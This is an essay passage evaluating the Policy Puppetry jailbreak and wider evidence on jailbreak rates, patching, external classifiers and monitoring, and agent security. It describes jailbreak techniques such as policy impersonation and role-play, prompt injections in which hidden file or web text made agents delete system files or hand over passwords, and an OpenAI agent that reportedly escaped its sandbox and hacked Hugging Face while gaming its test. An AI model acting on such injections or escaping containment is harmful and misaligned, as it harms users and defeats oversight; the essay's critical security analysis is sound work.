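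The evidence is less direct for the models of 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, for MLCommons, a body that develops AI benchmarks. They keep the list of attacks secret so that developers can't train against it, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes Policy Puppetry. But the two most successful categories resemble the two main parts of Policy Puppetry. Role-play and templates drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and "wrappers and schemas", which put a request inside a structured format, did so 32.8% of the time. Attacks that relied on encoding, small changes of wording or a direct order to drop the rules did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time.

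Across all the attacks, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the five larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognised the jailbreak format or failed to understand the disguised request, or that the judge may have misclassified their answers. When they checked the judge against human labels, they found that it had flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. Its error rate on safe answers must have been lower across the full benchmark, since it flagged only 18.65% of all answers under attack, but the exact percentages are still not very reliable.

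Cisco, which also sells AI security, reports lower success rates for closed models in *proprietary problems*. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% on GPT-5.4, but attacks spread over several messages succeeded 11.16% and 24.68% of the time, respectively. These figures don't measure Policy Puppetry separately either.

### Objections and replies

Programmers discussed the post at length on the forum Hacker News, in the thread *The Policy Puppetry Prompt*. One commenter dismissed the technique as a variant of asking a chatbot to pretend to be someone else, a trick more than four years old. HiddenLayer addressed this in a May 2025 webinar, which Martin moderated. The speakers were Schulz and Malcolm Harkins, the company's chief security and trust officer. According to an attendee's notes, they said that role-play had only sped up the search for a prompt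 that worked across models, that encoding had helped it work on more of them, and that most real attacks needed neither. They also said the text could be very short and didn't have to follow a strict format, as long as the model interpreted it as policy.

The medical chatbot test supports this reply for prompt injection, because that message contained no story. The post offers no such support for jailbreaks. Both versions of the template that McCauley and colleagues published for harmful content combine policy with fiction, so the commenter may be right about which part makes the jailbreak succeed. The reply also makes the claim harder to test. If Policy Puppetry needs no fiction, encoding or particular format, then a failure of the published template is little evidence against the technique, while almost any successful prompt that reads like a set of rules can count in its favour.

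McCauley and colleagues also call it the first bypass to work on almost all frontier models since developers began training them on an instruction hierarchy. The timing matters because Zou and colleagues had already shown in a 2023 paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which Maple and colleagues cite, that adversarial text found by computer search could work on more than one model.

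Readers who tried the prompt got mixed results. One reported that it failed on DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and on several models run locally, and concluded that HiddenLayer was lying or that someone had already fixed the problem. Another got it to work on V3 through a different service. Copilot refused one reader. Claude refused another but gave a third what looked like its system prompt. That text changed between tries and gave a knowledge cutoff of early 2023, although the model dated from 2025, so Claude may have made it up, as Gemini apparently did in HiddenLayer's 2024 test.

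Chance, different settings and extra filters could all explain why readers disagreed. In the webinar, an attendee reported that the technique had sometimes failed on GPT-4o in small tests. Martin answered that the team generally had no trouble with GPT-4o or Claude 3.7, and that an attacker can learn from each refusal and revise the prompt. When someone asked whether Policy Puppetry was stronger than PAIR, an older method that automatically rewrites a prompt after each failure, he suggested the two might work well together. It is realistic to expect a determined attacker to keep revising, but searching for a prompt that works on a particular target takes more effort than sending one unchanged prompt to every model.

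Other commenters objected to HiddenLayer's motive. One called the post an "advertorial" because it recommends the company's platform and shows it detecting the attack. Another compared the company to a window-glass firm that hires people to smash windows. In HiddenLayer's favour, it published the full template, so Chen and colleagues and Hacker News readers could check the attack, but the post gives no detection rate that would let them check the product in the same way. That omission matters more if developers cannot in practice patch the flaw, as the webinar's speakers argued.

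The longest argument on Hacker News was about whether the jailbreak is dangerous. One commenter wrote that a model explaining how to make a bomb is no more dangerous than a library book that does the same. Another replied that if developers can't stop a model from saying something, they can hardly trust it not to take a harmful action. Others answered that developers should put the safeguard on the model's actions, for instance by letting it send only commands from an approved list.

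The webinar's speakers said HiddenLayer's team had first developed the technique against agents, including a tax adviser, and that it could make models take harmful actions as well as give out forbidden recipes. They showed a recording in which a user asked Claude, which was operating a computer, to summarise a file. Text hidden in the file made Claude delete the computer's system files.

The library comparison has some merit as an objection to the post's examples. McCauley and colleagues warn that "anyone with a keyboard" can now ask how to enrich uranium, but they don't report checking whether the answers were correct or added anything to what a library holds. The comparison doesn't apply to the recording, where the user asked for nothing dangerous and had no chance to judge the text, because Claude already had permission to run commands and took them from the file.

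## Martin's argument that alignment training needs security outside the model

On the day HiddenLayer published Policy Puppetry, Martin said in Forbes' *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM’s Safeguards* (2025) that the vulnerability is "rooted deep in the model's training data" and so is "not as easy to fix as a simple code flaw". Developers can't rewrite the faulty lines, as they could in ordinary software, because whatever makes a language model obey policy-like text is spread through the same parameters as everything else it learned.

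Forbes quotes nothing more from Martin, and the rest of the case comes mostly from his colleagues. In order, the steps are:

1. The weakness comes from a model's training data, so a developer can't correct it as a programmer would correct a bug. This is Martin's own step.
2. Retraining suppresses one trick and leaves others. Kristin Sestito (2025), in *Universal Bypass Discovery*, a post on HiddenLayer's website, compares it to whack-a-mole and adds that it can make a model worse at legitimate tasks.
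3. A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so downloaded copies keep the weakness even if retraining succeeds. This follows from what open weights are, as with DeepSeek-R1, and Forbes doesn't attribute it to Martin.
4. Businesses therefore need software outside the model to detect attacks. Forbes attributes this conclusion to HiddenLayer, and Kristin Sestito recommends the company's own platform.

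Kristin Sestito's post, published five days after the Forbes article, repeats Martin's "rooted deep" remark almost word for word without crediting him. The company may have agreed on this wording from the start. The first step of Martin's argument remains untested.

### Can developers patch a jailbreak?

Other researchers are more optimistic about fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. Google has said that fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which is closer to HiddenLayer's position. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree with Google because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

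They are more worried that reports never reach anyone who could act on them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (which makes the Grok models) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. So a jailbreak that keeps working for months isn't necessarily unfixable, because the developer may not have tried to fix it.

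The two sides also mean different things by a fix. Developers can block one published prompt fairly easily, but removing the weakness behind it is much harder. FAR.AI's testers seldom copy public jailbreaks word for word because they expect developers to have patched the popular ones. Instead, they write new versions based on the same idea. This supports Kristin Sestito's point that blocking one trick leaves others, but not the suggestion that patching is futile, since patching makes attackers do more work.

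Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a useful test of HiddenLayer's argument. In June 2026, days after the model's launch, the US government cut off access to it over an alleged jailbreak that gave help with cyberattacks. The model came back with a new classifier, a component that sorts text into harmful and harmless. The classifier blocks that jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic patched a serious jailbreak within weeks, which HiddenLayer's argument would not lead anyone to expect, but it did so with roughly the kind of filter HiddenLayer recommends.

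### Open weights and missing knowledge

The point about open-weight models is correct, but it supports external monitoring only for some users. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can put a monitor in front of it, and the bank's customers can't remove the monitor. Someone who downloads the same model to get help with a weapon won't install one. FAR.AI tries to break each new leading open-weight model and has always succeeded within a few hours, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with Gleave on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

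For these models, Gleave puts more hope in removing dangerous material from the training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. When Kristin Sestito dismisses data filtering as infeasible, she is discussing the removal of every text that resembles a policy, which would be hopeless because configuration files are everywhere. Removing detailed weapons research leaves a model just as easy to trick, but an attacker can learn less from it.

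### Developers' own external defences

Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on written rules about what to block, in February 2025, two months before Policy Puppetry. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic deployed them with Claude Opus 4 that May and that OpenAI added layered defences to ChatGPT Agent in July. So two leading developers stopped relying on refusal training alone at about the time HiddenLayer was urging businesses to do the same. This is good evidence for Martin's conclusion, but it doesn't show that he persuaded anyone.

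In January 2026 Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic described an improved version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Classifiers that use little compute screen all the traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. The system also uses probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it writes. Probes aren't external monitoring in the usual sense, and a business that rents a closed model can't add its own.

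Unlike an outside company that sees only prompts and answers, the developer can also read reasoning that it doesn't show to users. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that even a jailbroken model's reasoning usually shows what it is about to do, and that he would monitor this reasoning if he could have only one layer of defence. A drawback of probes is that they depend on the same internal activity as the model's own refusals, so one prompt may defeat both.

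External classifiers are no guarantee either, since researchers have found ways around them too.

### FAR.AI's test of four leading models

In July 2026 Timm and colleagues tested whether attackers could still jailbreak the leading models with widely available methods. They collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 fixed attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The techniques included impersonating policy, the idea behind Policy Puppetry.

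The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they first tried every attack on eight requests per area. If an attack worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on half, they tried it on all 72. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in any one area, whereas HiddenLayer's definition isn't limited to one area.

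| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools. For the two models that withstood the attacks, the figure is a statistical lower limit on the cost of finding a jailbreak, if one exists.

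Three automated judges had to agree before an answer counted as a success. People checked 600 answers and found that the judges had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. The zeros may also be too low, because at that average miss rate, an attack that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold.

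Still, the gap between the models is far too large to blame on the judges, and it is strong evidence against any claim that all leading models are equally easy to break. It is weaker evidence about alignment training, because Timm and colleagues tested each product as its developer ships it, filters included. They can't tell whether Claude and GPT refused or something else blocked the answer. They give much of the credit to more than a year of work on layered defences. If they are right, Claude's and GPT's resistance is better support for Martin's conclusion than the other two models' failures.

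The results for Grok are also relevant to the whack-a-mole argument. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas the newer model did no better or somewhat worse. Gleave's explanation is that developers started with biology, where it is easier to say which questions are dangerous, and have not yet put the same work into the other areas.

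The test left out attacks that adapt to a model's refusals, and it covered chat, not agents. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". That caution proved justified five days later, on 3 August, when Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had drawn help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Cisco had also found that none of 15 closed models was free of risk when attackers kept trying over several messages. In Cisco's study, such attacks succeeded about 45 percentage points less often against Grok 4.1 Fast when its reasoning mode was on, so a setting that users may never see can greatly affect how often attacks succeed.

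Gleave nevertheless now believes that defenders can win when the danger is a model giving detailed help over a long conversation, though he thought the problem unsolvable for most of his decade in the field. The attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor detecting it. He estimates that a determined expert now needs weeks to break the best-defended systems.

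### Two meanings of alignment

Forbes concluded that the age of "secure-by-alignment AI" might be over before it had begun. Alignment there means reliably refusing harmful requests, which jailbreaks do test. AI safety researchers often use the word to mean that a model, left to itself, pursues the goals its developers intended. Jailbreaks reveal little about alignment in this sense, because a model that an attacker can easily talk into explaining a poison may have no tendency to harm anyone. Nor does refusing every such request show that a model won't cheat on a task when it is unmonitored.

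An incident that Gleave discussed on The Cognitive Revolution falls under the second meaning. During an internal test, an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked Hugging Face, the model library. Gleave saw this as a familiar failure, a model gaming its test instead of doing the task. He thought it was worse this time because the model could now break into other companies' systems. OpenAI had removed the model's cyber safeguards for the test, so better refusal training in the released product would not have helped.

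Gleave was most struck that Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, which he called a failure of monitoring. So there is a case for external monitoring under both meanings of alignment, but Policy Puppetry is evidence only for the case under the first.

### From harmful text to harmful actions

Martin has given two interviews to The Data Exchange, Ben Lorica's technology podcast. The first, *Beyond Guardrails*, was about Policy Puppetry. In the second, *Securing the "YOLO" Era of AI Agents*, from February 2026, he discussed OpenClaw, a free AI assistant that runs on the user's computer. It can browse the web, manage a calendar and run commands. Lorica describes it as "entirely vibe-coded", meaning AI wrote the program from loose instructions.

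Martin and three colleagues had set out the technical case that month in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026). In their demonstration, a user asked OpenClaw to summarise a web page, and hidden text in the page gave the researchers lasting control of the assistant. The danger had shifted from a model writing something harmful to a model running an attacker's commands and handing over its user's passwords.

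They blame OpenClaw's design more than the model. OpenClaw let the language model decide which files to open and which commands to run without ever asking the user for approval, although a model that has read hostile text can't be trusted with such decisions. It also built its system prompt partly from files that the assistant could edit, so one successful injection could carry over into every later conversation.

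Most of their remedies are limits that ordinary code can enforce. They recommend that the user approve tool calls and any change to the system prompt, and that each tool do one narrow job inside a sandbox and leave an auditable record. They also recommend sending all traffic through a single point where a classifier checks for injections. They warn against using another language model to judge the traffic, since the same hidden text may fool it.

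This argument is better than the one from April 2025 because most of it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. If a clinic's booking assistant has no access to other patients' records, even a cleverly written referral letter can't make it reveal them. But such restrictions can be inconvenient. An assistant that keeps asking for approval is less useful, and people who have to approve every action will start to approve without reading. HiddenLayer's chief executive, Chris Sestito, said in a press release the next month (HiddenLayer, 2026) that security must evolve "without limiting the very autonomy" that makes agents valuable. That is hard to reconcile with Martin's remedies, which work by limiting autonomy.

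### The price of false alarms

A detector makes mistakes too, and when attacks are rare, most of its alarms are false. Suppose a company receives a million prompts, 100 of which are attacks. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts:

Attacks caught: 100 × 0.99 = 99

False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Fewer than 1% of the flagged prompts are attacks. The detector would have to flag only about one in 10,000 harmless prompts for its false alarms to equal the number of attacks it catches.

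A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and their errors were unrelated, both checks would flag 98 of the same attacks and about 100 of the same harmless prompts. In practice they will often misjudge the same prompts, so the gain is smaller. Cunningham and colleagues report that *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.05% of real traffic, or about 500 prompts in a million. Kristin Sestito gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for HiddenLayer's platform.

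The harm a false alarm does depends on how the software responds. If the software only logs the prompt, somebody has to read the log, but if it blocks the prompt, a customer gets no answer. Gleave once asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the system classified this as a risky biology question and switched him to a less capable model. A developer can be that cautious about biology, but it is much harder to be so cautious about programming, where malicious code can look a lot like ordinary code and where AI companies earn much of their money.

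### HiddenLayer's surveys

The hundred attacks in that calculation are hypothetical, and a business would need to know the real number. HiddenLayer's annual AI Threat Landscape Reports don't provide it, because they count how many companies report a breach, not how many attacks occur.

For the first edition, HiddenLayer (2024) surveyed 150 IT security and data science leaders. Only 14% said their companies were planning and testing for attacks on AI models. For the second edition, HiddenLayer (2025) surveyed 250 IT leaders. *Top 5 AI Threat Vectors in 2025* (Pearcy, 2025) describes these leaders as responsible for securing or developing AI. In the second survey, 45% of organisations had chosen not to report an AI breach because they feared damage to their reputation. "Shadow AI" in the table is AI that staff use without official approval.

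| Edition | People surveyed | AI breaches | Shadow AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 150 | 77% identified one in the past year | 61% call it a problem |
| 2025 | 250 | 74% definitely knew of one in 2024 | 72% call it a major risk |
| 2026 | 250 | 31% don't know if they had one | 76% call it a definite or probable problem |

The company's year-to-year comparisons don't always match its own figures. According to the 2025 release, breaches rose from 67% to 74%, but the headline figure a year earlier was 77%. The 67% may leave out people who only suspected a breach. Either way, a seven-point rise could easily be chance with samples of this size. According to the 2026 release, concern about shadow AI rose from 61% "in 2025", but that figure comes from the 2024 edition. The release also gives 250 respondents, while the report's web page, HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), cites research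 from more than 500 security professionals.

IBM's annual study of data breaches (2025) reported a far lower figure, with 13% of organisations having suffered a breach of an AI model or application. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so neither figure disproves the other. A respondent who counts every successful jailbreak as a breach will report many more breaches than one who counts only stolen data.

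A vendor's survey can show what potential customers worry about and how they spend their budgets. It is poor evidence of how often attacks succeed, particularly when the vendor uses the results to sell its product, as HiddenLayer's *The Most Comprehensive AI Security Platform* does with the figures on shadow AI and agents. Even if the answers are accurate, jailbreaks don't appear to be the main problem. In the 2025 edition, 45% of respondents traced breaches to malware in models from public repositories, and 33% to chatbots. A business with the first problem should inspect model files before running them, because a monitor that reads prompts would come too late.
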